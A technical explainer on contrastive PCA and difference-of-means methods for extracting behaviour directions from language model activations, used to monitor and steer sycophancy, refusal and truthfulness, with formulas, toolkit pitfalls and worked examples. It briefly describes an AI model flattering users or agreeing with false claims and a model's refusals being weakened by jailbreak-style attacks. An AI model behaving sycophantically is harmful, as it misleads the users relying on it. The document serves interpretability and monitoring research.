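# Contrastive PCA on language model activations: how behaviour directions are extracted, and where the method fails

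## Residual streams, contrast data and principal components

Contrastive principal component analysis (contrastive PCA) refers to two related statistical procedures that compare two datasets and return the directions that stand out in the comparison. In research on language models, the data are activations, the numbers a model computes internally between reading a prompt and producing its next word. A researcher records activations while the model shows some behaviour, such as telling the truth or refusing a dangerous request, records them again while it does not, and looks for a direction that corresponds to the change in behaviour. If the search succeeds, the direction can be used to measure the behaviour and perhaps to control it. A failed search can go unnoticed, because the procedure nearly always returns some direction, whether or not the behaviour has one.

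### Activations and directions

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Almost all of today's assistants are transformers, networks that pass the tokens through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token position has a vector, or ordered list of numbers, called the residual stream. In GPT-2-XL, an early open model, this vector has 1,600 entries, according to *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023). Each layer reads the stream and writes to it, so the stream holds the running representation that the model uses to produce its next token, according to *VIAS* (2026), which introduces a method for steering several values at once.

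*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, expresses the residual stream at any layer as the input token's vector plus everything that the components of the layers so far have added to it. These components are attention modules, which carry information from one token position to another, and multilayer perceptrons, small networks that transform the information at each position. (The survey leaves out a rescaling step for simplicity.) Subtraction is a natural tool here because subtracting one run's stream from another's at the same layer cancels whatever both runs added equally.

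Each activation is identified by a layer and a token position, and the experimenter has to choose both. When Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) look for a concept in *Representation Engineering*, they read the last token of the prompt by default, reasoning that the model is about to make its prediction there. Experimenters usually choose the layer by trying them all.

A list of 1,600 numbers is also a point in a space of 1,600 dimensions, and a direction in that space is an arrow of some fixed length. Why look for arrows, when one could simply look for the entry that tracks honesty? Barez and colleagues answer that no operation in the residual stream singles out the individual entries. One could rotate the whole coordinate system and the computation would be the same, so a concept has no particular reason to line up with one entry. (The GPT-2-XL experiments are a small complication: on one prompt,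 the first 1,120 entries of a vector for weddings steered the text towards weddings more strongly than all 1,600 did.)

The linear representation hypothesis holds that concepts correspond to directions, so that adding more of a direction to the stream pushes the model's behaviour accordingly, and how far an activation points along the direction roughly measures how much of the concept is present. The strong version covers all concepts and the weak version only some. Barez and colleagues find support for the weak version in the success of simple linear classifiers and of steering, but they also list many counterexamples, including features spread over several interacting subspaces, and they call the hypothesis a useful approximation in some settings. Contrastive PCA needs only the weak version, provided it holds for the behaviour being studied. Even a direction that works may not be the whole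 representation. Barez and colleagues warn that a direction which steers a model towards or away from refusal may be one of several structures that represent refusal.

### Intact and compromised runs

Suppose a user tells an assistant that Sydney is the capital of Australia. In one run the assistant replies that the capital is Canberra, and in another the same assistant agrees with the user. The first run is intact, meaning that the behaviour under study (correcting a false claim) is present, and the second is compromised, meaning that the behaviour has failed. Researchers call this failure sycophancy. Papers more often use the terms "positive" and "negative" than "intact" and "compromised", but these can be confusing because a paper on sycophancy will typically call the sycophantic answer positive, even though it comes from the compromised run.

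A contrast pair consists of an intact run and a compromised run, matched on everything the experimenter could match. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, built pairs from multiple-choice questions with two answers. They appended the letter of the sycophantic answer to one copy of the question and the other letter to a second copy, so the two texts differ by a single token. They recorded the activation at that token. To study what they call a function, such as honesty, Zou and colleagues keep the model's response the same and vary the prompt before it, so that only one prompt calls for the function. Experimenters can also compare whole responses of both kinds, but these are much less closely matched.

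In the multiple-choice version, the experimenter supplies the answer letter, so the activation comes from a model processing a sycophantic answer placed where its own would go. A direction found this way may or may not also govern the model's free replies, so Panickssery and colleagues tested theirs on open-ended questions too.

Loosely matched pairs are more likely to contain a confound, a property that differs between the two sides along with the behaviour. *AutoLexSteer* (2026), a paper on building contrasts automatically, lists length, syntax, shared vocabulary, answer format and task framing as properties that commonly differ when only the concept should. In the Sydney example, an assistant that gives in may answer in four words, while one that corrects the user will probably explain itself. A direction extracted from such runs could be largely a direction for short answers. Even the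 single-token pairs can have this problem. Panickssery and colleagues observed that the activations at the answer letter also reflect whether it is A or B, so the letter would be a confound if the sycophantic answer were usually A.

### Variance and principal components

If a residual stream had only two entries, each activation would be a point on a graph, and a few hundred runs would make a cloud of points centred on their mean. The variance along a line through the centre is the average squared distance from the centre to the points' perpendicular projections onto that line. It is large if the cloud is long in that direction and small if the cloud is thin. The covariance of the two entries is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when points farther to the right also tend to be higher, which makes the cloud lean. The two variances and the covariance form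 a two-by-two table called the covariance matrix, and the variance along any line through the centre can be calculated from this matrix.

Suppose both entries have variance 5 and their covariance is 4. The cloud is then elongated along a 45-degree line. Multiplying a vector by the covariance matrix usually changes both its length and its direction. But a vector along that line becomes nine times as long and keeps its direction, and a vector perpendicular to the line is unchanged. Vectors that a matrix scales without turning are its eigenvectors, and the scaling factors, here 9 and 1, are its eigenvalues. Each eigenvalue of a covariance matrix is the variance of the cloud along the corresponding eigenvector.

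Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these axes and ranks them by variance. The review *Representation Learning* (2012) describes its output as the orthogonal directions of greatest variance in the data, which are the leading eigenvectors of the covariance matrix. The method is the same for vectors with 1,600 entries, although with 200 runs at most 199 of the axes have any variance. The sign of an eigenvector is arbitrary, so PCA doesn't show which end of an axis means "more sycophantic". The researcher has to determine that by looking at examples.

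A component's explained variance is its eigenvalue divided by the sum of all the eigenvalues. For the long axis of the cigar, this is 9 out of 10, or 90%. Researchers often keep just enough components to reach a chosen share of the variance. For example, *Modelling chronic stress as excitation-inhibition perturbation in recurrent working-memory networks* (2026), a computational neuroscience paper, keeps the fewest components that together explain at least 90%.

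The word "explained" is misleading, because the figure only measures how much of the spread remains when each point is described by its position along the chosen axes. It doesn't show what causes the spread, since PCA doesn't take into account which points came from which runs. Suppose the long axis of the cigar reflects the length of the user's message, and the short axis has all the intact runs on one side and all the compromised runs on the other. The first component then explains 90% of the variance but is useless for telling the two kinds of run apart, even though the second separates them completely while explaining only 10%.

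Taking differences within contrast pairs before running PCA removes much of this irrelevant spread, but PCA still looks for the direction of greatest variance. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) calls a feature salient if the data vary strongly along it, and notes that an unwanted feature can mislead the search if it is salient in the paired differences. PCA also fails if the pairs are perfect, so that every paired difference is the same vector. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) notes that the differences then have no variance, which leaves the first principal component undefined. A plain average of the differences would give the right direction in this case.

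### Monitoring and steering

A direction has two uses, monitoring and steering. Monitoring computes how far the activation from a new run points along the direction, as a single number. Siddique, Turner and Espinosa-Anke (2025), in *Dialz*, a software toolkit for this kind of work, use a sycophancy direction to score two human-written replies to the same question, and the reply that agrees with the user gets the higher score. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the residual stream while the model generates text. Panickssery and colleagues gave a Llama 2 model the suggestion that people should eat only dessert at every meal. Its reply called this a great idea when they added the sycophancy vector, and recommended a balanced diet when they subtracted it. A related operation, ablation, removes the part of the residual stream that lies along the direction.

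A direction that succeeds at one use may fail at the other. The direction for short answers would detect sycophancy very well in any data where the sycophantic answers are also the short ones, but adding it would presumably just make the assistant terse. Zou and colleagues call the two uses reading and control, and say explicitly that good reading is evidence only of correlation. To support a causal claim, they ask for experiments that stimulate or suppress the direction. To show that the direction is necessary, they ask for it to be removed and the model's loss of performance measured, and to show that it is sufficient, they ask for it to be put back to see whether the behaviour returns. The distinction between reading and control is still in use, and *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) is entirely about the gap between them.

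### Where the methods came from

Researchers ran PCA on differences before the current language models existed. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) looked for a gender direction in word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word. They ran PCA on ten difference vectors, such as the one from "she" to "he". The first component explained most of the variance, according to the forum post *contrast pairs drive the empirical performance of contrast*.

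Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, applied contrast pairs to language model activations. They wanted to find out, without using labels, whether a model represents a statement as true, so they answered each yes-no question both ways, which gave pairs with one true member and one false. The members also differ because one ends with "Yes" and the other with "No", and the researchers removed this difference by subtracting the mean of each group, "Yes" and "No", from its members. Since "Yes" is right for some questions and wrong for others, the remaining difference due to truth points one way for some pairs and the opposite way for the rest, which creates variance that PCA can find. Their main method, contrast-consistent search, instead trains a small classifier to give the two answers probabilities that add up to one, but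 taking the top principal component of the differences came within about a percentage point of it on average. The simpler method is still in use, and *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) includes it among the existing methods it studies.

Three 2023 papers applied the idea to behaviour. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* subtracted the activations of one prompt from those of another and added the result back during generation. Zou and colleagues used the name representation engineering for a broader programme that studies a network's whole representations rather than its individual neurons and circuits. They ran PCA on the difference vectors, often from only 5 to 128 stimuli, and called the first component the "reading vector". Panickssery and colleagues (later papers usually cite the work as Rimsky) averaged the differences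 across hundreds of pairs, without using PCA to construct the vector, and called the method contrastive activation addition. People now loosely call all of these methods "difference of means". *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) rightly criticises this, because the average of a set of differences and their first component can point in different directions. Researchers disagree about how much the distinction matters in practice. Panickssery and colleagues cite earlier work that found the two similar, while *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) cites a report that the average often performs better.

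A method called contrastive PCA already existed outside language model research. Abid, Zhang and colleagues described it in *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2017), for problems such as finding subtypes of cancer in patients' gene measurements. Ordinary PCA will probably find differences of sex and ancestry instead, because those are larger. But healthy people also vary in sex and ancestry, so contrastive PCA looks for directions in which the patients (the target data) vary a lot and healthy controls (the background data) vary little. A number called the contrast weight sets how heavily background variance counts against a direction. The researchers illustrated the method with 5,000 images of handwritten zeros and ones laid over photographs of grass. The first two ordinary principal components captured the grass and did not separate the digits. With other photographs of grass as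 the background data, contrastive PCA separated the images into two clusters, one for each digit. Photographs of bicycles or sky worked nearly as well. A journal version, *Exploring patterns enriched in a dataset with contrastive principal component analysis*, followed in 2018.

### One name, two computations

"Contrastive PCA" now has both meanings. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025), which reworks the method of Burns and colleagues, uses "contrastive principal components" for the principal components of the paired differences. *Skin-Deep* (2026), a study of how fragile safety training is, uses "contrastive PCA" in Abid and colleagues' sense, with activations from a safety-trained model as the target and those from its base model, before safety training, as the background. The older sense is standard outside language models. Jackson, Carilli and Pachter (2026) assume it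 in their genomics paper, *The Rayleigh Quotient and Contrastive Principal Component Analysis II*. However, de Oliveira, Garg and colleagues (2025) report in *Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA* that few people have adopted the method, because users have to tune the contrast weight.

To keep the two methods distinct, this report calls PCA on paired differences *difference PCA* and the method of Abid and colleagues *cPCA*. (The toolkit *EasySteer* (2025) uses "Diff PCA" for a version of the former.) In the example of the assistant and its misinformed user, difference PCA takes each pair, subtracts the activation when the assistant corrects the user from the activation when it gives in, and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. cPCA does not need pairs. It could take all the runs in which the assistant gives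 in as the target and all those in which it corrects the user as the background, then find directions along which the target varies more than the background. Abid and colleagues distinguish this from methods that look for a difference in means between two groups. Because cPCA centres both datasets before comparing them, it would not detect an effect of giving in that moved every activation by the same amount in the same direction.

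## How contrast data become a direction or a subspace

Difference PCA and cPCA both start with activations from intact and compromised runs, and they share most of their steps. The researcher builds the data, chooses a layer and a token position, records the activations, arranges them in a matrix, decomposes it, determines the sign of the resulting direction, decides how many components to keep, and projects new activations onto them. Toolkits have defaults for several of these steps, and the defaults may differ between toolkits.

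Suppose a researcher wants to extract a sycophancy direction from 200 contrast pairs. Each pair starts from a question in which the user asserts something false, as in the Sydney example. The model's residual stream has 4,096 entries, the same width as in Llama 3.1 8B.

### Four sources of compromised runs

An assistant that usually corrects its users won't readily produce 200 runs in which it fails to correct them. The researcher can prompt it for such runs, write them, collect them as they occur, or use a different version of the model.

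The easiest way to produce contrast data is to tell the model how to behave. Siddique and colleagues built a function into their toolkit that takes two opposed phrases, such as "filled with love" and "filled with hate", puts each one after the words "Act as if you are extremely", and combines the two instructions with a list of sentences, typically 100 to 500 of them. For sycophancy, the phrases might be "eager to agree" and "willing to disagree". The two prompts in a pair differ only in the instruction, but the activations can reflect the meaning of the instruction's words as well as the behaviour it calls for. A model that flatters the user because the prompt told it to may also be in a different internal state from one that flatters without being told to, and these data cannot show whether the two states share a direction.

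With opposed completions, the researcher writes both answers and places them after the same prompt. The single answer letters used by Panickssery and colleagues are the most closely matched version. Whole-sentence completions also differ in wording and probably in length. One is usually closer to what the model would have written itself, so part of the activation difference could reflect unexpected text rather than sycophancy.

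Waiting means sampling the model repeatedly and labelling the results afterwards. Li, Guruprasad and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering*, did this for errors in reasoning. They sampled up to eight solutions to each mathematics or programming problem, sorted them into correct and incorrect, and kept only the problems with at least one of each. (They recorded the outputs of individual attention heads rather than the residual stream, but the design is the same for either.) These failures are genuine, since the same model went wrong on a prompt that it can also get right. However, the correct and incorrect responses are no longer matched. An incorrect solution may be longer or use another method, and it may be sound up to the step where it fails. Li and colleagues average over all the tokens of all the incorrect solutions to a problem, so the average for errors includes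 the sound early steps, and long solutions count for more than short ones. Keeping only problems with mixed results also selects those of middling difficulty. In the sycophancy example, a false claim that the assistant always corrects would contribute nothing, so the researcher might need far more than 200 questions to get 200 pairs.

The remaining design compares two checkpoints, saved versions of one model from different stages of its training, on the same prompts. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct further to refuse harmful requests, including requests disguised to get past its existing training. The average harmfulness score under these attacks fell from 0.65 to 0.05, so the earlier checkpoint provides the compromised runs and the later one provides the intact runs. This design matches prompts better than any other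 because they are identical, but it doesn't control for anything else the extra training changed, such as the tone or layout of replies.

Pan and colleagues point out that comparing checkpoints from before and after the extra training leaves out abilities the model already had. If it could already recognise toxic content, training did not have to change that ability, so it will not appear in the comparison. A direction from two checkpoints therefore describes what training added, which may be only part of what the behaviour depends on.

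### Where to read the activations

The usable token positions depend on the design. In these transformers, the activation at a token depends on that token and earlier ones, not later ones. Two runs of one model on the same prompt therefore have identical activations at the last prompt token, and their paired difference there is zero. With opposed completions or sampled failures, the researcher has to record activations somewhere in the response. With opposed instructions or two checkpoints, the activations already differ at the last prompt token.

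The wording and length of the reply can't affect the activation at the last prompt token, because the model has not written anything yet. But some of the behaviour may not have taken shape by then. An assistant might open with the same courteous phrase whether it is about to give in or to disagree, and the state that produces it could be much the same in both cases.

Two completions diverge at the answer token, such as the letter in a multiple-choice pair, so activations read there also encode which letter it is. Averaging activations over the response smooths out differences between single tokens and can capture a behaviour that is spread over several sentences, but it also mixes stages of the reply that may have little in common. Pan and colleagues used the position of the first generated token, which is a compromise between reading before the reply and averaging over it.

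Toolkits generally read activations at the last token of the text. Dialz, the toolkit of Siddique and colleagues, does so by default, ignoring the padding tokens that make texts equally long for batch processing. The documentation for *train_steering_vector*, a function in another Python library called steering-vectors, gives the same default. This is the last prompt token only if the text is just a prompt. If the researcher has supplied whole completions, it is the completion's last token, which may well be a full stop.

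The researcher then runs the model on all 400 texts and saves the residual stream at the chosen position. Saving every layer at once takes little effort and gives 12,800 vectors for a model with 32 layers. Repeating the later steps for each layer also takes little effort and produces a separate direction for every layer.

### The matrices and the formulas

At one layer and position, let *x*ᵢ be the activation from the compromised run of pair *i*, and *y*ᵢ the activation from its intact run. The paired difference is δᵢ = *x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ. The matrices *X*, *Y* and *D* hold the compromised activations, the intact activations and the differences as rows. Each matrix has 4,096 columns and one row per pair, which is 200 rows here and *n* in general.

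The mean difference is

*m* = (1/*n*) Σ δᵢ

and it is also the mean of the compromised activations minus the mean of the intact ones. Pairing makes no difference to it. The researcher could shuffle the intact runs so that every false claim about Sydney sat beside a correction about something else, and *m* would be exactly the same.

Uncentred difference PCA looks for the direction along which the differences are longest on average. It takes the vector *v* of length one that maximises the mean of (*v*·δᵢ)², where the dot stands for the projection of δᵢ onto *v*. The solution is the leading eigenvector of

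*M* = (1/*n*) Σ δᵢδᵢᵀ

in which each δᵢδᵢᵀ is a table, 4,096 by 4,096, of the products of every two entries of δᵢ. The next eigenvectors give the further components.

Centred difference PCA subtracts *m* from every difference first, and so uses the leading eigenvectors of

*C* = (1/*n*) Σ (δᵢ − *m*)(δᵢ − *m*)ᵀ = *M* − *mm*ᵀ

This is ordinary PCA applied to the differences. The subtraction removes any shift shared by all the pairs. Lengerich and Xing use a similar approach in genomics, analysing the differences between cases and controls in *Differential Principal Components Reveal Patterns of Differentiation in Case/Control Studies*.

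Unlike the mean difference, difference PCA depends heavily on the pairing. Write *T* for the covariance matrix of the compromised activations, *B* for that of the intact ones, and *R* for the covariance between the two members of a pair. Multiplying out the formula for *C* gives

*C* = *T* + *B* − (*R* + *R*ᵀ)

If the members of a pair share a topic, the topic shifts both activations in similar ways, so *R* is large along the topic direction and subtraction cancels most of the variance there. If the researcher pairs the runs at random, *R* is close to zero and the topic variance from the two sets adds up, so difference PCA performs worse than PCA on either set alone.

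Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025), who built the EasySteer toolkit, offer a variant that they call "Center PCA". It first finds the midpoint of each pair,

*p*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ + *y*ᵢ)/2

and then runs PCA on all the vectors *x*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ and *y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ, which makes 400 rows in the example. The name suggests centred difference PCA, but the result is the uncentred kind. Subtracting the midpoint leaves δᵢ/2 for one member of the pair and −δᵢ/2 for the other. The 400 vectors therefore have a mean of exactly zero, and their covariance matrix is *M*/4, which has the same eigenvectors as *M*. To keep the two apart, "pair-centred PCA" is a better name for this variant.

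Pooled PCA puts all 400 activations into one set without subtracting anything within pairs. If μ is the mean of the whole set, its components are the leading eigenvectors of

*P* = (1/2*n*) Σ [(*x*ᵢ − μ)(*x*ᵢ − μ)ᵀ + (*y*ᵢ − μ)(*y*ᵢ − μ)ᵀ]

which works out as (*T* + *B*)/2 + *mm*ᵀ/4. Here the shift between the two kinds of run does count towards the variance, but it competes with all the variation in topic and phrasing that the two kinds share. Li and colleagues rejected PCA on raw activations for this reason. They argue that if they had applied it to the incorrect solutions directly, the leading directions would have described the topic or difficulty of the problem instead of the error.

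cPCA, finally, uses the leading eigenvectors of

*K* = *T* − α*B*

with the compromised runs as the target, the intact runs as the background, and α as the contrast weight. Abid and colleagues keep the top *k* of these eigenvectors. With α at zero this is ordinary PCA on the compromised runs, and in the limit of very large α the method accepts only directions that have no background variance.

The two methods called "contrastive PCA" treat the intact variance in opposite ways. As the formula for *C* shows, difference PCA adds it to the compromised variance and relies on the pairing to cancel what is irrelevant, while cPCA ignores the pairing and subtracts it. If the intact runs vary a great deal along a direction, independently of their partners, that variance raises the direction's score in difference PCA and lowers it in cPCA. Swapping the two kinds of run does not change the direction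 that difference PCA returns, because reversing every δᵢ leaves *C* and *M* unchanged. After the same swap, cPCA finds the directions in which the intact runs vary more than the compromised ones.

Abid and colleagues advise choosing a background that contains the structure one wants to remove. They suggest, for example, using measurements from before a treatment as the background for measurements from after it. Two checkpoints, one from before training and one from after, fit that description rather well, with the training as the treatment. *Skin-Deep* uses this arrangement.

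### Decomposing 200 pairs

The covariance matrix of 4,096-dimensional vectors has almost 16.8 million entries, but *D* has only 819,200. Most software works on *D* by singular value decomposition (SVD), which factors it into the product *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where Σ is a matrix of scaling factors called singular values. The rows of *V*ᵀ are the same directions that an eigendecomposition of *M* would give, and squaring each singular value and dividing by 200 gives the corresponding eigenvalue.

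Kim and You (2023), in *PCA, SVD, and Centering of Data*, describe centring as an indispensable step of PCA, but SVD alone does not include it. Li and colleagues call their method PCA, but their formulas compute an SVD of the difference matrix without centring it, so the method is uncentred difference PCA.

The number of directions available depends much more on the number of runs than on the width of the model. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions its rows span, so 200 rows give a rank of at most 200. (The rank *k* of a subspace is different, because the researcher chooses it.) Centring lowers the maximum to 199, because the centred rows add up to zero and the last row can be calculated from the others.

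| Estimator | Matrix in the example | Shape | Maximum matrix rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | *m*, the average row of *D* | 1 × 4,096 | 1 |
| Uncentred difference PCA | *D* | 200 × 4,096 | 200 |
| Centred difference PCA | *D* with *m* subtracted from each row | 200 × 4,096 | 199 |
| Pair-centred PCA | half of each difference, and its negative | 400 × 4,096 | 200 |
| Pooled PCA | *X* above *Y*, common mean subtracted | 400 × 4,096 | 399 |
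| cPCA | *T* − α*B* | 4,096 × 4,096 | 398 |

The figure for pair-centred PCA is 200, not 400, because half the rows are the other half with the sign reversed. For cPCA, *T* and *B* each have rank at most 199, and at most 199 eigenvalues of *K* can be positive.

cPCA is the method for which these limits matter most. With 200 intact runs, at least 3,897 of the 4,096 dimensions have no background variance whatsoever, simply because there are too few runs to fill them. If α is very large, cPCA restricts itself to those dimensions and will take some accident of the compromised sample for structure that the intact runs lack. A larger set of intact runs would help, and since cPCA needs no pairs, these are often easy to get.

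Pan and colleagues compare their two checkpoints by fitting a rule that predicts the later checkpoint's activation from the earlier one's, instead of subtracting activations one prompt at a time. The rule is *Wx* + *b*, where *x* is the earlier checkpoint's activation, *W* is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and *b* is a fixed vector. The predicted change is then (*W* − *I*)*x* + *b*, where *I* is the identity matrix. They apply SVD to *W* − *I* and keep the first *k* right singular vectors.

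This method differs from difference PCA in two ways. First, any shift that training applied equally to all prompts goes into *b*, which is left out of the SVD, so the effect is similar to centring. Second, a leading right singular vector of *W* − *I* is a direction in the earlier model's activations that strongly influences the change made by training. The change itself is along the corresponding left singular vector, which may point in a different direction. The method also requires a lot of data. Each row of *W*, with its entry of *b*, has 4,097 unknowns, so infinitely many choices of *W* and *b* would fit 200 prompts perfectly.

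### Which way the direction points

The sign of a principal component is arbitrary. If *v* is an eigenvector of a covariance matrix, then −*v* is also an eigenvector, with the same eigenvalue and so the same variance along it. The numerical routine determines which of the two is returned. The mean difference has a fixed sign because the subtraction sets its direction, from intact to compromised.

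The labels determine the sign of *v*. Xu and colleagues project the positive and negative activations onto *v*, average each group, and multiply *v* by −1 if the positive average is lower. In the example, positive means compromised. The difference between the two averages is *v*·*m*, so this rule makes *v* point to the same side as the mean difference *m*.

The rule therefore works poorly when *v* is nearly perpendicular to *m*. The two averages are then almost equal, so noise determines which is larger, but the software still returns a signed direction. A researcher can check for this by computing the cosine between *v* and *m*, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the cosine is close to 0, the sign is unreliable.

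The code for representation engineering sets the direction's sign by a vote instead of an average. *Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.repe_utils.rep_readers* (Floyed, 2024) adapts this code for the PandaGuard package. For each pair, this version checks whether the positive member has the higher or lower projection. If the positive member is higher in 120 of the 200 pairs and lower in 80, the sign is positive. A tie also gives a positive sign. The vote weights every pair equally, whereas a few pairs with very large gaps can flip the sign of an average. The two rules will agree whenever the direction separates the runs well.

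Floyed's version stores the signs separately from the directions. If a user adds a stored direction to the residual stream without first multiplying it by its sign, it has an even chance of steering the model the wrong way.

### Projecting new activations

The researcher now has up to 200 components and keeps the first *k* of them. If *k* is 1, scoring a new activation *h* takes one dot product, *v*·*h*, where *v* is the component kept. Floyed's code subtracts the stored training mean from *h* before projecting. This shifts every score by the same amount, which a comment in the code calls moot because the scores are used only for comparison. The shift would matter if the researcher wanted a fixed threshold at zero. Because every token has its own activation, the researcher must also choose how to score a whole text. Siddique and colleagues offer the average over tokens (the default), the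 score of the final token, and the highest score of any token.

If *k* is greater than 1, projection gives *k* numbers, which the researcher has to combine. Li and colleagues subtract the mean activation of correct solutions from *h*, project the remainder onto their *k* components, and take the squared length of the result. They had centred on individual problems when building the subspace, but a new problem has no average yet, so they use one mean for all problems. They then set a threshold at a chosen percentile of the scores of correct solutions and treat anything above it as an error in progress. Squaring discards the sign, so an activation that departs from the mean in the direction opposite to the errors scores as high as one that departs equally far towards them.

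The length of the vector also matters for steering. A principal component has length one by convention, while the mean difference is as long as the average gap between compromised and intact activations. Adding the mean difference once moves an activation by that gap, but adding a unit vector may hardly affect it. A steering strength of 1 can therefore be a very different intervention in different papers, and anyone comparing two estimators has to put their vectors on the same scale first.

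### What the toolkits compute

Whether difference PCA is centred often depends on which library function the code calls. Many Python programs use the PCA class of scikit-learn, a standard machine learning library. According to the documentation of scikit-learn's *PCA*, the class centres its input before applying the SVD and has no setting to turn this off. A programmer who passes it a matrix of differences therefore gets centred difference PCA, whether or not they intended to centre the differences.

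The representation engineering code centres the data explicitly. Floyed's version subtracts the mean of the training vectors and then calls scikit-learn, which centres them again to no effect. How this affects the mean difference depends on the order within each pair. The code seems designed for mixed order, because its sign step looks up which member of each pair is positive, which would be unnecessary if the positive member always came first. If the members of each pair are shuffled, about half the differences run from intact to compromised and the rest run the opposite way, so their mean nearly vanishes. With 200 pairs, it is typically about 7% of its unshuffled length. The truth experiments of Burns and colleagues had this mixed order by design. Centring then removes very little, and the result is close to uncentred difference PCA. If the positive member always comes first, the same code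 produces centred difference PCA. Readers therefore can't tell which estimator the researchers used unless the methods section reports whether the pairs were shuffled.

The formulas in Siddique and colleagues and in Xu and colleagues involve no shuffling and always subtract the negative member of a pair from the positive. It is less clear whether the differences are centred. For Dialz, Siddique and colleagues define the direction as the one that maximises the squared length of the projected differences, with no mean removed, which is uncentred difference PCA. But they also call it the first principal component, which normally implies centring. Xu and colleagues write only that they apply PCA directly to the differences. If either toolkit passes the differences to scikit-learn's PCA, they are centred regardless of the published formula. Centring makes no difference to pair-centred PCA, because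 its vectors already have a mean of zero.

*Two bugs in repeng*, a blog post by bamdad, documents silent centring in repeng, a library that, as Siddique and colleagues note, derives from the code of Zou and colleagues. Bamdad kept the positive prompt fixed at "Tell me about oceans." and varied the negative prompt over a list of neutral words. Since every *x*ᵢ was the same, centring cancelled it completely and left only the variation among the neutral words. At every layer, the direction that repeng returned was identical, up to sign, to the first principal component of the negative activations alone, and so had nothing to do with oceans. The formulas predict this result, since *T* and *R* are zero and *C* equals *B* when the positive is constant. Bamdad limits the complaint to fixed positives and makes no claim about repeng's normal use, in which both prompts vary.

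IBM's *activation-steering* library also had a bug in its PCA centring, which its notes list as fixed in July 2025. The notes recommend the "pca_pairwise" method to users who want results closer to those in the accompanying paper. Anyone comparing directions from the library should therefore record its version and the method they selected.

Whether a direction comes from PCA or a plain average can depend on the library's default. Dialz defaults to PCA, and steering-vectors defaults to the mean. Two researchers who each used one of these libraries with default settings on the same contrast pairs would be comparing different estimators, probably without realising it.

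The choice of PCA solver can also change the resulting vector. scikit-learn selects a solver automatically from the shape of the data, and for matrices this wide it can choose a randomised approximation to the SVD. The same blogger found that repeng did not fix the random seed, so identical data gave a different vector on each run. The difference was too small to notice for strong concepts, but for weak or abstract ones the cosine between runs was between 0.52 and 0.90. Requesting the full solver avoids this variation and is quick enough for 200 rows.

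## What the mathematics says about the leading component

A researcher who takes the first component of the paired differences as a sycophancy direction assumes that sycophancy accounts for more of their spread than anything else does. That may be false. It may also be true of the raw differences and stop being true once the code has centred them. An example in two dimensions shows both problems. (The example, its variants and the other calculations below that name no source are this report's own.)

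### What centring removes

Suppose the residual stream has only two entries. In every pair, the activation moves by 2 along axis 1 when the assistant gives in to the user. The topics are not perfectly matched, so the two members of a pair also differ by 1 along axis 2, upwards in half the pairs and downwards in the other half. Half the paired differences are therefore (2, 1) and half are (2, −1). Their mean *m* is (2, 0), which is exactly the effect of the behaviour.

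Uncentred difference PCA uses the matrix *M*, the average of δδᵀ over the pairs. Its diagonal entries here are the average squares, 4 and 1. The off-diagonal entry is the average of 2 × 1 and 2 × (−1), which is zero. The leading eigenvector is therefore axis 1, and its eigenvalue is 4 out of a total of 5, or 80%. This is a share of the energy (the average squared length of the differences) rather than the variance, because the method does not subtract a mean.

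Centring subtracts the mean, (2, 0), from every difference and leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). The first component is now axis 2, the topic, and it explains 100% of the variance. A researcher who chose between the centred and uncentred results by explained variance would pick the centred one and get the topic direction instead of the behaviour direction.

The same thing happens in any number of dimensions if *m* lies along the leading eigenvector of *M*. *Capturing the Denoising Effect of PCA via Compression Ratio* (2022) points out that centring then removes the first uncentred component and leaves the others and their eigenvalues unchanged, so the first centred component is the second uncentred one, and so on. In practice, the paper found that the mean and the first uncentred component were almost aligned. Kim and You discuss a folk rule based on this, running an SVD without centring and skipping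 the first component. The rule does no harm in most applications of PCA, because the mean is an uninteresting offset. In difference PCA, however, the mean is the average effect of the behaviour, so skipping it discards what the researcher was looking for.

*An eigenanalysis of data centering in machine learning* (2014) proves that the squared cosine between the first components of centred and uncentred PCA is at least the squared cosine between the centred component and the mean. In the example, the centred component is perpendicular to the mean, so this lower bound is zero, and the two components are at right angles. If the topic direction instead overlaps with the behaviour, so that the differences are (3, 1) and (1, −1), the mean is still (2, 0), and the centred component lies along the topic direction, now 45 degrees from the mean. By the theorem, the two components are then at most 45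 degrees apart. The actual angle is about 32 degrees, and the uncentred component is about 13 degrees from the behaviour direction.

Centred difference PCA can still find a behaviour whose effect varies in strength. Suppose that, regardless of topic, giving in moved the activation by 4 in half the pairs and not at all in the rest. The mean would still be 2, but axis 1 would have a variance of 4 and would again be the leading component. Shuffling the order within pairs, as the representation engineering code does, also makes the method work.

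Leaving the mean in is no guarantee either. Increase the topic variation from 1 to 3, so that the differences are (2, 3) and (2, −3). The diagonal entries of *M* become 4 and 9, and uncentred PCA also returns the topic, with 9/13 or 69% of the energy. Since *M* = *C* + *mm*ᵀ, the general condition is easy to read off for a nuisance (any variation unrelated to the behaviour) that is perpendicular to the shift. If the shift is the same in every pair, the first uncentred component is the behaviour only if

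|*m*|² > the largest nuisance variance

where |*m*| is the length of the mean difference. A shift that varies in strength has its own variance to add to the left-hand side. No number of extra pairs will help if the condition fails, because it concerns the true variances and not the estimates of them.

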